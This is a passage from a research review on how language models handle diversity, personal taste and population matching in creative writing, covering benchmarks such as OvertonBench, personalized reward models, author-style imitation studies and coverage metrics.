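In the pool that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, only 132 responses answered a request for one metaphor with a menu of several. Post-trained models would offer such menus often if aggregation made up for lost variety in creative work. All but one of the menus were introduced with an explicit cue, such as an offer of metaphors for different moods. The behaviour was concentrated in 5 of the 15 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a menu in 86% of its 50 responses, and Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 82% of theirs. These three models produced 125 of the 132 menus, while the five OpenAI models produced none.

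Without the menus, the effective number of vehicles falls from 6.2 to 1.9. So aggregation occurs, but only in a few models, and it is not a general result of post-training. Most models gave one metaphor, usually about a river, and nothing else in their responses compensated for the narrow choice.

The menus were also less varied than the total suggests. Each named 4.6 vehicles on average, often the same ones. The sculptor appeared in 116 of the 132 menus (88%), and the pickpocket in 91. River, by far the most common vehicle in single answers, was missing from 53 menus. Each menu offered a real choice, but a second request would probably have produced another menu that included the sculptor.

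Users can also ask for a list. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, found that requesting several candidates in one pass produced more variety than sampling them separately, at comparable quality. Giving several options to someone who asked for "a metaphor" assumes that the person wants to choose.

### Measuring coverage

On matters of opinion, researchers can now measure how much of the Overton window a response covers. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) present OvertonBench, which uses 60 questions about politics, values and everyday life. They avoided yes-or-no questions, which they consider too unrealistic for a benchmark. They recruited 1,209 people to resemble the US population. Each participant took three questions and, for each one, wrote their own view, rated how well the responses of eight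 models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

A clustering algorithm grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A response covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5. The score for a response is the share of viewpoints it covers:

Coverage(M, x) = (1/|W(x)|) Σ<sub>y∈W(x)</sub> 1{y ∈ M(x)},

where the last term is 1 if the response covers viewpoint y and 0 if it doesn't. Averaged over the questions, the models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Even if a viewpoint counted as covered when any of the eight models represented it, the score was only 0.69.

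This measure gives every viewpoint equal weight. On gun control, a response that represented one view held by 61% of participants and another held by 5% would cover two of six viewpoints and score 0.33. A second version weights viewpoints by popularity, so the same response would score about 0.66. The models averaged 0.48 on this version, so they represented common views somewhat better than rare ones.

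The viewpoints are uncertain because each question had only about 60 participants, and the algorithm divided them into as many as 19 groups, which leaves about three people per group. The ranking of models also changed with the subject. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the others. Because the rankings differed so much between two kinds of opinion question, there is little reason to expect the scores to predict how well a model covers the range of possible poems.

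A creative version could keep the voting but would need a different question, because readers don't hold a metaphor as they hold a view. Participants could write a metaphor and rate other people's, and the algorithm could group those with similar tastes. Each group would then rate every item on a model's list, and the list would cover a group if it contained at least one item that the group liked. If G is the set of taste groups and q<sub>g</sub>(s) is group g's average rating of item s, the score for a list S would be

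(1/|G|) Σ<sub>g∈G</sub> 1{max<sub>s∈S</sub> q<sub>g</sub>(s) ≥ 4}.

All models would have to give lists of the same length, since nearly everyone would like at least one metaphor in a list of a hundred. The researchers would also need to make sure that people had written the human metaphors, which Schaeffer and colleagues could not do in their pilot.

Diversity coverage, a measure defined in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), does not require a reference set. It divides the total quality of a list's distinct answers by the highest total possible for a list of that length. Suppose a list of five has three equivalent river metaphors rated 8 out of 10, a thief metaphor rated 6 and a candle metaphor rated 5. Only one of the river metaphors counts, so the score is (8 + 6 + 5)/50 = 38%.

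Liu and colleagues asked 18 open models for 50 answers to each query, including creative ones such as "Tell me a funny joke". On 1,000 queries from real chatbot logs, the best single model scored 23.8%. Choosing the best model for each query afterwards would have raised the score to 33.0%, so different models give a good range of answers to different queries.

This measure handles new ideas better than a comparison with a reference set, because an answer can count even if no person has given it. But a single reward model rates the quality of every answer, so work that appeals strongly to a minority may score poorly. The measure also doesn't account for how widely the answers are spread, so fifty distinct metaphors about weather would score as well as fifty on subjects from weather to banking if the ratings were equal.

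### Training for coverage

Developers can also train a model to cover the window without being asked. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) do this for moral and social questions. Their training data pair everyday situations with perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. For each situation, the model being trained writes several responses, each containing a list of perspectives followed by a summary. Training then makes the higher-scoring responses in the group more likely.

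The reward has three parts:

R = α<sub>cov</sub> r<sub>cov</sub> + α<sub>uniq</sub> r<sub>uniq</sub> + R<sub>fmt</sub>.

Here r<sub>cov</sub> is the share of reference perspectives that the response matches, r<sub>uniq</sub> is the share of its listed perspectives that are distinct, and R<sub>fmt</sub> is a small bonus for the correct layout. Coverage has five times the weight of uniqueness. An embedding model finds the matches, and each perspective can match only one reference, which prevents several versions of the same point from each earning credit.

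Training raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 21.0 to 47.2 on test situations from the same source as the training data. The score estimates how fully a response expresses the reference perspectives. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when the prompt explicitly asked for several perspectives. The trained model's lead did not carry over to new questions in an adapted version of OvertonBench, where it scored 0.428 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.441. It still did much better there than the untrained Qwen3-8B with an explicit prompt, which scored 0.337.

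Fu and colleagues also trained a smaller model without the uniqueness reward. Its responses kept getting longer and more repetitive without improving coverage. On situations with five reference perspectives, giving uniqueness the same weight as coverage made nearly every listed perspective distinct but lowered the main score from 54.6 to 43.7. A model trained to write varied poems could similarly pad its list with near-copies, or make the poems different at the expense of their other qualities.

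For poems, the model would have to return complete works instead of a summary. The reference list is a bigger obstacle. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a similar approach that rewards a model for the number of correct answers in a set, which also requires a known list of correct answers. Nobody has such a list for poems about the sea, and a model rewarded only for matching one would learn to avoid anything new.

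*Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a way around this. The model writes several candidates in sequence, and training favors sets whose members do well under different trade-offs between several rewards. With a single fixed reward, the variety of the sets stopped growing early in training. For poems, the rewards might be wit, plainness and strangeness, so one poem in the set could be very funny and another very plain. Developers would not need a list of acceptable poems, but they would need reward models that score these qualities roughly as readers would.

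## Writing to a stated taste

Someone who knows they want a bleak poem doesn't need five poems in different moods. Steerable pluralism serves this person better, but how well it works depends on how much the model can learn about what they want. That information usually comes from a named attribute, writing samples, a stored profile, or a record of past choices.

### What the model has to go on

A request for a "bleak, unrhymed" poem about the sea specifies two attributes. A short program can check most of "unrhymed" by comparing line endings. "Bleak" could mean a drowned sailor or an empty beach in February, so judging it takes a human reader or a suitable reward model. Sorensen and colleagues note that some attributes allow only one faithful answer, as when an ethical framework settles a moral dilemma, while others, including most creative ones, leave room for disagreement.

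Writing samples can convey preferences that the user can't describe. *PersonalBench* (2026) measures how well models imitate individual writers. In one of its prompts, the model is given five randomly chosen posts by an author and must write a new post on a given topic with the same sentence structure, tone, vocabulary and punctuation habits. The model has to separate the author's style from their subjects. If all five posts are about gardening, plant metaphors may reflect the author's style or only the subject. The prompt in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) makes this easier by listing the features to copy, including cadence, density of imagery and the narrator's distance from events. The natural test is whether a reader who knows the author could tell that someone else wrote the new text.

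A stored profile is a description that the system writes once and reuses. In its second method, *PersonalBench* has a model analyse the samples as a forensic linguist would, then includes the resulting profile in a later prompt. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, guides the model's next-sentence suggestions with a list of five traits of the participant's style. A user can read and correct a profile, but the model can't recover anything the profile omits. One way to choose what to include is to compare an author's stories with what a language model would typically write. Kumar and colleagues do this for their "Author Writing Sheet", which is described in *Personalized Image Generation from an Author Writing Style* (2025). An evaluator has to check both that the profile is accurate and that the text matches it, since a text can perfectly match a profile that is wrong.

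Past choices show what a person likes to read, which may differ from how they write. The model might receive several pairs of stories, with the preferred one in each pair marked, and have to work out why the person chose it. Someone who chose a ghost story over a romance may like ghosts, short sentences or unhappy endings. Because the person hasn't named an attribute, the only real test is whether they like the story the model writes.

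### How far tastes differ

Personal steering is worthwhile only if people want different things. To find out whether they do, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to Infinity-Chat queries and 25 judgments for each of 500 pairs of responses. People often disagreed about which response in a pair was better, and on some pairs their answers were spread almost evenly across the options.

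Automatic judges match human ratings less well when people disagree about the responses or when the responses are similar in quality. Jiang and colleagues compared average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four language models prompted to act as judges, and found weaker correlations in both cases. Some of this drop is statistical, because when responses have nearly the same average rating, there is little variation to predict and even an excellent judge will show a weaker correlation. The errors still matter because training can turn even a small, unwarranted difference in reward into a tendency in the model's responses.

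Low agreement between raters can come from stable differences in taste or from careless rating. For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) collected enough choices per person to look into this. Each of 60 people chose between the passages in 100 pairs, mostly from novels, poems and amateur stories, with some written by models. Three people judged each set of pairs. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), averaged 0.14 and never rose above 0.38. The participants did share some tastes, since only six of the 60 preferred the human passages to the model-written ones overall. If the remaining disagreement reflects taste, a person's earlier choices should help predict their later ones.

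### A separate reward for each reader

An ordinary reward model gives a response y to a prompt x a single score r(x, y), whoever asked for it. Fein, Russo and colleagues, in *LitBench*, trained such models for creative writing on 43,827 pairs of stories from Reddit. A common training loss for a pair is

−log σ(r(x, y<sub>chosen</sub>) − r(x, y<sub>rejected</sub>)),

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Minimising it raises the score of the chosen text above that of the rejected one. If half the readers choose each text, the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal. The model then treats the texts as interchangeable, even if every reader has a strong preference.

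A personalized reward also depends on the user u. One of the methods that Chung and colleagues tested amounts to

r(x, y, u) = (w<sub>base</sub> + 0.1 f(u)) · e(y).

Here e(y) is an embedding of the text, w<sub>base</sub> is a set of weights shared by everyone, and f(u) is an adjustment that a neural network computes from the user's survey answers and demographic details. The text with the higher reward is the one that the user should prefer. (The prompt x doesn't appear on the right because these readers judged passages without prompts.) An averaged reward would instead be

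r̄(x, y) = (1/N) Σ<sub>u</sub> r(x, y, u),

which is the same for all N users.

Suppose Ann and Ben both like polished writing, with a weight of 1. Ann also likes bleakness, with a weight of 2, and Ben dislikes it, with a weight of −2. A metaphor comparing time to a candle burning down scores 1 for bleakness and 0.5 for polish, while one comparing it to a river scores 0 for bleakness and 0.8 for polish.

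| Metaphor | Ann's reward | Ben's reward | Averaged reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| River | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A model trained on the averaged reward writes about the river for both of them. This is the better choice for Ben, but Ann loses most of what she could have had.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, start from a similar weighted sum, but use 17 measurable features of a text instead of the embedding. They fitted a separate model to each of 101 readers, who together judged 1,471 stories, and the readers fell into two groups. One, made up mostly of lay readers, gave more weight to readability, sentence structure and varied vocabulary. The other, which included most of the critics and professional writers, gave more weight to themes, rhetoric and changes of mood. However, the experts and lay readers came from different datasets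 and had read different stories, which may explain some of the contrast. Marco and colleagues also found that preferences were predicted better by models in which features can interact than by a simple weighted sum, since a reader might, for example, enjoy long sentences in a ghost story but dislike them in a comic one.

Chung and colleagues report that a model trained on 90 of one person's choices predicted that person's other choices with 75.8% accuracy, and that training on only 15 choices gave about 70%. A model trained to predict the majority's choice reached 67.7%. These figures probably overstate the personal models' accuracy. The researchers tested each model after each of ten passes through its training data and kept the best test result, and each personal test set had only ten pairs. If they picked the best pass separately for each test set, even random guessing would score about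 74%, assuming the ten results were independent. Successive versions of one model are far from independent, so the true inflation is smaller, but it affects the personal models more than the majority model, whose test sets were about 20 times as large.

Logistic regression is a simpler method, and they didn't pick its best pass in this way. It predicted about 62% of a person's choices, which is clearly better than chance. But this doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from individual taste, because a model trained on one person's choices also learns what most people like. So the case for personalized rewards still rests more on the low agreement between readers than on successful prediction.

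### Stories for one reader

Predicting a choice is easier than writing a story that the person will enjoy. *PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi, 2025) tried to write such stories with prompts alone. A language model reads a person's history and writes a description of their taste. It then plays the part of that person, draws up three to five criteria, and uses them to criticise a draft story. The system revises the draft and repeats the process up to seven times. Each person's history contained only one choice between two plots in one dataset and four film reviews in the other.

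On the plots, the full method beat stories written without information about the user in 98% of comparisons. It won 83% against stories revised the same number of times using general criteria such as coherence and surprise, and 67% against a prompt that included the user's history. The personal criteria mattered most. The full method won 69% against a version without them, but only 51% against a version that had the criteria and no written description of the user. A language model made all these judgments, and Ueda and Takayanagi discarded about half of the comparisons because the verdict changed when they swapped the order of the stories. The gains were much smaller on the film dataset, where the full method averaged 7.49 out of 10 and the prompt with the history averaged 7.23.

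They also asked 14 graduate students to rank stories written for them, in four sets of three. The average rank, where 1 is best, was 1.35 for the full method, 1.98 for revision with general criteria, and 2.67 for the prompt with the history. General revision did better than personalization without revision, so much of the full method's lead over the prompt with the history may have come from the extra drafts. Its lead over general revision is a fairer estimate of what the personal criteria added. A comparison with stories revised to suit a stranger would be even better, because it would test whether the criteria had to be the reader's own.

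### Imitating a known author

Researchers have better evidence on imitation, because readers can compare the result with an author's published work. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked language models and 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes to each write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, worked from instructions and examples in the prompt. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between a human excerpt and an AI one without knowing which was which.

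| Readers and method | Chose AI for style | Chose AI for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, prompting | 29% | 27% |
| General readers, prompting | 51% | 57% |
| Trained writers, fine-tuning | 74% | 58% |
| General readers, fine-tuning | 80% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mainly report odds ratios, which sound more dramatic than percentages. For the trained writers' judgments of style after fine-tuning, their ratio is 8.16. This corresponds to the 74% in the table, because (0.74/0.26)<sup>2</sup> is about 8.1. The same conversion gives the percentages for prompting.

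Fine-tuning produced imitations that convinced trained readers, but samples in the prompt were not enough. Newer models may do better from samples, although post-training tends to weaken in-context steerability, a model's ability to shift its output in response to examples or descriptions in the prompt. Fine-tuned models did better than the human imitators on style for 29 of the 30 authors, and the amount of text available for an author made little difference. Because the human excerpts were also imitations, the study doesn't show that readers would prefer a model's imitation of Han Kang to her own writing.

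The two groups of readers also used different standards. The trained writers agreed moderately about the style of the prompted excerpts (a kappa of 0.58), while the general readers hardly agreed (0.10). An imitation that satisfies most general readers may therefore seem clumsy to someone who knows the author well.

### Tastes that users can't describe

All of these methods need some evidence of what a person wants, and people are often poor at providing it. Ziems and colleagues connect this with the "gulf of execution", Donald Norman's term for the gap between wanting to do something and knowing how to do it. For example, a user may recognise a good poem but not know how to ask for one.

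General questions about reading habits help only a little to predict people's choices. Chung and colleagues asked participants about their favourite genres, their reasons for reading, and how much they valued things like rich characters or an original style. The best method that used these answers predicted 63.4% of the choices of unseen participants. It used shared base weights, so part of its success must come from tastes that most people share.

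Instead of asking people to describe their taste, a developer can show them examples and ask them to choose, but how well this works depends on how the system uses the choices. When Chung and colleagues put five of a person's choices into a language model's prompt, the model correctly predicted about 56% of that person's other choices, compared with 61% when the prompt contained their survey answers instead. They recommend collecting choices if a developer can train a model on them, and otherwise putting survey answers in the prompt.

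For a single poem, a question about that poem is probably more useful than either. If the user asks for something bleak about the sea, the model could offer two opening lines, one about a drowned sailor and one about an empty beach, and ask which is closer. The user can answer without any critical vocabulary. Answering takes time, though, so someone who wants a quick verse for a birthday card might prefer a decent guess.

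### Caricature and repetition

A model can also understand a request and overdo it. Asked for a story "by a Nigerian grandmother", it may produce proverbs and cooking pots because the label most readily suggests them. To avoid such stereotypes, Sorensen and colleagues propose considering attributes in combination, so that a retired engineer in Lagos who reads detective novels isn't reduced to three separate stereotypes. Sample texts are a better remedy when they exist, because they contain the ordinary sentences that a label leaves out.

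Models can overuse stated styles in the same way. A profile that lists "uses short sentences for emphasis" can lead to a short sentence at the end of every paragraph. The risk is greater if the profile records only how an author differs from typical model output, since it leaves out what the two share. *PersonalBench* asks for a subtler detail, how the author's formality shifts within a piece. A profile could also record how often a habit occurs, so that the model doesn't use it at every opportunity.

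Fine-tuning also appears to reduce how much the model's own habits show through the imitation. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained readers liked prompted excerpts less when a detection program classified them as AI-written with higher confidence. Features of style, above all the density of clichés, accounted for 16.4% of that effect. After fine-tuning, the figure was 1.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

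A system that learns from past choices has the opposite problem of fitting too well. If Ann's reward for the candle metaphor is 2.5 and everything else scores lower, a model that maximises her reward will write about the candle whenever she asks about time. She gets the candle instead of the river that everyone else gets, but she still gets no variety. The record of her choices also reinforces itself, because she can only choose among the things the model shows her. If it never offers her a comic poem, her choices will never reveal that she likes them.

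The simplest approach is for a model to use Ann's past choices to rule out what she dislikes, without letting them decide everything else, and to include something unfamiliar now and then. It can also write a range of poems within her taste. Ueda and Takayanagi suggest letting users choose or adjust the criteria, so Ann could delete "must be bleak" when she tires of it.

### The writer's own voice

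When people use a model to help with their own writing, what matters most is often that the text still sounds like them, but they never think to say so. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of these 55, 28 either generated less than 40% of their text with it or didn't use it to write at all. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

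Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without a model did, but they were about as satisfied with the result. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy users than in the group without a model. People who used the model only lightly, for instance to look things up or get advice, gave answers similar to those of people without one.

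The study randomly assigned access to the model, not how people used it. Those who handed over the writing may have cared less about the essay or had weaker opinions to begin with, so the study can't show that heavy use caused all of the difference. The satisfaction scores still suggest that asking users whether they are happy is a risky way to measure steering, because people can be content with a text that they don't recognise as their own.

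A second experiment avoids the problem of self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments on each, had three models revise the drafts, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. Even when asked to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, whereas the students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons. A model asked to correct only the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

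An instruction to preserve the writer's voice is therefore not enough. Asking the model for comments and making the changes oneself is safer, and is close to what the light users did. Another option is to limit each suggestion. One prompt in *Who Owns the Text?* requires the model to add exactly one sentence of fewer than 20 words, so the writer can judge each addition before going on. Neither approach suits someone who wants a finished speech by the evening, though that person may accept a speech that sounds a little unlike them.

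### Whose style to allow

Sorensen and colleagues list hate speech among the attributes that a developer might refuse, but they admit that any such list will be partly arbitrary, like the boundary of an Overton window. In creative work, the most disputed attribute is the style of a living author.

US copyright does not protect style as a separate element, and writers have always learned by imitating one another. But Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, note that many people who commented to the US Copyright Office objected to AI imitation. They also cite legal scholar Sobel's argument that expressive choices the law doesn't protect individually may be protectable in combination. After the imitation experiment, they interviewed 21 of the writers. Many had lost confidence in their own judgment after learning they had preferred AI excerpts. The writers called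 for publishers to require disclosure of AI use and for stronger copyright protection.

Chakrabarty and colleagues make a different, economic argument. Whether unlicensed copying counts as fair use in the United States depends partly on its effect on the market for the original. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, about 0.3% of what the writers in the study would charge for a manuscript of that length. The researchers argue that if readers also prefer the result, it could compete with the books the model learned from. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Readers compared short excerpts and did not buy books, and the $81 excludes the work of turning raw output into a novel.

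Refusing requests that name a living author would be easy to implement, but a user could get around it by pasting in a few pages and asking for more of the same. The prompt in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* already works from a sample and tells the model not to mention the author in the story. A rule against fine-tuning on an author's collected works without permission would be better targeted, because such fine-tuning was the method that convinced trained readers. The rule would still let novelists fine-tune a model on their own books and let readers ask for a story a bit like one they had enjoyed.

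## Matching a population of writers or readers

A request such as "Write a bedtime story for my daughter" gives a model almost no information about which tastes to follow. Under distributional pluralism, the model should match a population, producing each kind of story over many such requests as often as some group of people would. For creative work, however, a group has two distributions: the stories its members would write and the stories they would like to read. The 2024 definition describes the first. The difference hardly matters for opinions, because people usually hold the views they state. But a story's writer and reader are usually different people, and even one person may write romances and prefer to read ghost stories.

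### What people write and what they like

Fan fiction shows how far what people write can differ from what they prefer to read, because the same community does both. Jing, DeDeo and Ahn (2019), in *Sameness Attracts, Novelty Disturbs, but Outliers Flourish in Fanfiction Online*, analysed 609,812 short works from Archive of Our Own, a large fan-fiction site. They scored each story's novelty by how far its vocabulary was from the average of stories about the same fictional world posted in the previous six months. More novel stories received fewer "kudos", the site's version of likes. After controlling for factors such as popular character pairings, a rise of 0.05 in novelty, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with about 22% fewer kudos. A few extreme outliers did very well, however, including a Marvel story that repeats the sentence "I am Groot" 437 times and had more kudos than any other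 work on the site.

A model matched to what these fans like would therefore stay closer to the average story than a model matched to what they write, though it would occasionally produce something very unusual. Kudos are an imperfect measure of what fans like, since a story that few people open can't collect many, however good it is.

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, showed non-experts poems by ChatGPT and by well-known poets. The participants rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty, perhaps because simpler poems are easier to understand. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, judged the same poems far less favorably. These results are compatible, because a critic's judgement can differ from what non-experts enjoy. But a model can't write like famous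 poets and match these participants' preferences at the same time.

Matching a population of readers also requires a rule for turning preferences into frequencies. Suppose 60 of 100 readers like a candle metaphor best, 40 like a thief metaphor best, and all 100 rank a river metaphor second. If each reader gets one vote, the river gets none, so a matched model never writes it, even though every reader would be fairly happy with it. If the model follows average ratings, the river might rate highest. Matching writers doesn't require such a rule, because each writer asked for one metaphor writes one.

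### Who counts for a bedtime story

Sorensen and colleagues leave open which population a general assistant should match. For a bedtime story, the writers might be parents, professional children's authors or everyone online. The readers might be children or the parents who read the story aloud.

Internet users don't write in equal amounts, so matching a model to all of them is a less neutral choice than it may seem. The 609,812 works that Jing and colleagues studied came from 86,583 authors, an average of about seven each, so a model matched to the texts gives prolific authors more weight than a model matched to the people. Web text also contains few answers to requests for stories. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) reports that literature accounts for about 33 million of the 3.89 billion documents used to pre-train the open model OLMo 3, or less than 1%.

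Published poets are a more skilled population, but their published poems have usually been revised by the poet and selected by an editor. Matching those poems is different from matching what poets would write if asked for a verse on the spot. A fan community's shared conventions suit requests for stories set in its fictional world, but they suit other requests less well. Jing and colleagues note that the site's users are disproportionately young women, largely from the United States and Britain. Some of the stories carry adult ratings, so a bedtime story matched to the whole archive would sometimes be unfit for a child.

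Matching even a sensible population can pass on habits that parents may not want. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) analysed 62,873 bedtime stories that 16 models wrote from prompts identical except for the word "daughter" or "son". Stories for sons contained 8.5% more words related to agency (acting and achieving) and 6.7% fewer related to communion (warmth and connection). They also contained 18.9% more words for high assertiveness and 14.4% fewer for high sociability. The agency gap is less than half a word in a 150-word story, so a parent would be unlikely to notice it in one story, but it recurs across thousands.

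Human storytelling has gendered patterns too. Muthukumarana and colleagues cite earlier research that found differences in what happens to male and female characters in fairy tales. They had no human stories written to the same prompts, so we can't tell whether the models exaggerate or soften the human pattern. Their standard is that changing the child's gender should not systematically narrow the roles and activities on offer when a prompt leaves the child's interests open. A model calibrated to traditional fairy tales could fail that standard by accurately reproducing their gendered patterns.

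An accurate overall match can also hide errors about particular groups. In a hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group prefer option A. A model that reverses the two figures still gets the overall 50% right, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. If the options were animal stories and space stories, the model would usually give each group the kind it wanted less. This could happen even if users never named their group, because their spelling, language and vocabulary often give clues to it.

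Current assistants' default stories don't resemble those written by any of the obvious populations. Hamilton and Mimno generated 20,000 stories with small 2026 models from four developers, using five prompts such as "Write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%. The table gives the frequency of three words per million words of text.

| Word | Model stories | Recent novels | Web fiction | OLMo 3's post-training stories |
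|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

Amateur stories from Reddit had rates similar to those in the novels. None of these writers were responding to the bare request "Write a story". People given that request might well repeat one another more than novelists do, but it seems very unlikely that half of them would choose a lighthouse.

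### Measuring the mismatch

When responses fall into a fixed set of categories, Jensen-Shannon divergence is a common way to compare a model with a population. It uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(P) = −Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>.

The divergence between a human distribution P and a model distribution Q is the entropy of their average, minus the average of their entropies:

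JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 bit when they have nothing in common. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to show you an image from a human poem or one from a model's poem. The divergence is how much information, on average, the image gives you about the result of the toss.

Take an invented case in which people asked for a poem about the sea choose a storm, a grave and a mirror 40%, 30% and 30% of the time, while a model chooses them 90%, 5% and 5% of the time. The average distribution is 65%, 17.5% and 17.5%, with an entropy of 1.284 bits. The human distribution has an entropy of 1.571 bits and the model's has 0.569, so

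JSD = 1.284 − ½(1.571) − ½(0.569) ≈ 0.21 bits.

The result depends on how the researcher sorts the images. If the storm and the grave count as one category, "the dangerous sea", people choose it 70% of the time and the model 95%, and the divergence for the same poems falls to 0.09 bits. Opinion surveys avoid this problem because the questionnaire fixes the categories in advance.

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to an international opinion survey, before and after post-training, with people's answers. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

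| Model | US, before | US, after | Japan, before | Japan, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Tulu version) | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Every model moved further from both populations. A personality questionnaire gave the same result, except that GPT-3 moved closer, from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about GPT-3 because they couldn't confirm that the two versions OpenAI offered were a base model and its post-trained counterpart.

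The base models were not good matches either. The distance between the American and Japanese respondents was only 0.26, so the Japanese public matched Americans more closely than any of these models did. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since the models are several generations old. It also used multiple-choice questions, and writing a poem doesn't involve choosing from a fixed list of options.

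### Neighbourhoods around human answers

Yang and colleagues' framework, published in August 2026, uses no categories. They collect human responses to a task and split them at random into two equal halves. One half, the reference set H, represents what people write. The other half shows how well a fresh sample of people would match it. They then take a set M of model responses of the same size.

After embedding the responses, Yang and colleagues compress the vectors, keeping 90% of the variation among the reference responses, and measure the distance from each reference response to its 15th-nearest neighbour in H. The median of these distances becomes the radius ε. Each human response thus sits at the centre of a neighbourhood with radius ε, and all the neighbourhoods together make up the human region. If d(x, S) is the distance from x to the nearest member of a set S, the two scores are

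Coverage = |{h ∈ H : d(h, M) ≤ ε}| / |H|

In-boundary rate = |{m ∈ M : d(m, H) ≤ ε}| / |M|.

Coverage is the share of human responses that have a model response nearby. The in-boundary rate is the share of model responses that fall inside the human region.

In the worked example, four people each suggest a use for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. The model's first idea is close to both lasso answers and its second matches the swing, but none is close to the belt, so coverage is 3/4. Two of the model's three ideas are close to a human one, so the in-boundary rate is 2/3.

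The full study had three tasks. In the first, people and models named unusual uses for a rope. In the second, they listed ten words as different from one another as possible, and each list counted as one response. The third used Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words. Yang and colleagues ran five open models at two temperatures and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the human data.

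| Task | Coverage, models | Coverage, held-out humans | In-boundary, models | In-boundary, held-out humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | .352 | .889 | .944 | .900 |
| Unrelated words | .386 | .894 | .977 | .930 |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | .467 | .885 | .966 | .899 |

The models covered about 40% to 53% as much as the held-out humans did. Larger samples raised coverage but did not close the gap. For fan fiction, the best model setting covered 35% of the reference stories with 200 stories and 55% with 2,000, while 200 human stories covered 66%. On the other two tasks, too, a tenth as many human responses covered slightly more than the best model did. Pooling all 20,000 fan-fiction stories from the five models at both temperatures gave about 79% of the coverage of 2,000 human stories.

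Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased average coverage for the rope, as well as for the word lists (from .220 to .552) and fan fiction (from .399 to .534). In-boundary rates fell slightly, from .985 to .969 for the word lists and from .973 to .959 for fan fiction. Yang and colleagues suggest that responses outside the boundary are arguably less useful. But even at the higher temperature, the models on average left the human region less often than people did. A new human story often falls outside the region because nobody in the reference set wrote anything like it, so an in-boundary rate well above the human one may mean that a model's responses are too conventional.

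### What the models missed

The models did worst on unusual responses. Yang and colleagues ranked the human responses from central to peripheral and looked at the outermost 30%. In fan fiction, the best model setting reached 26% of these stories, compared with 62% for the held-out humans. In the word task, the figures were 15% and 65%.

They also compared the 1,085 human stories that this setting covered with the 915 it missed. The covered stories more often named an established Harry Potter character (89% against 60%) or a familiar place such as Hogwarts (37% against 17%), and they contained more dialogue. The missed stories had more sentence fragments and were about twice as likely to include characters from outside the series. Romances between a man and a woman were somewhat more common among the covered stories, and romances between two men were slightly more common among the missed ones,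 though the latter difference could easily be chance.

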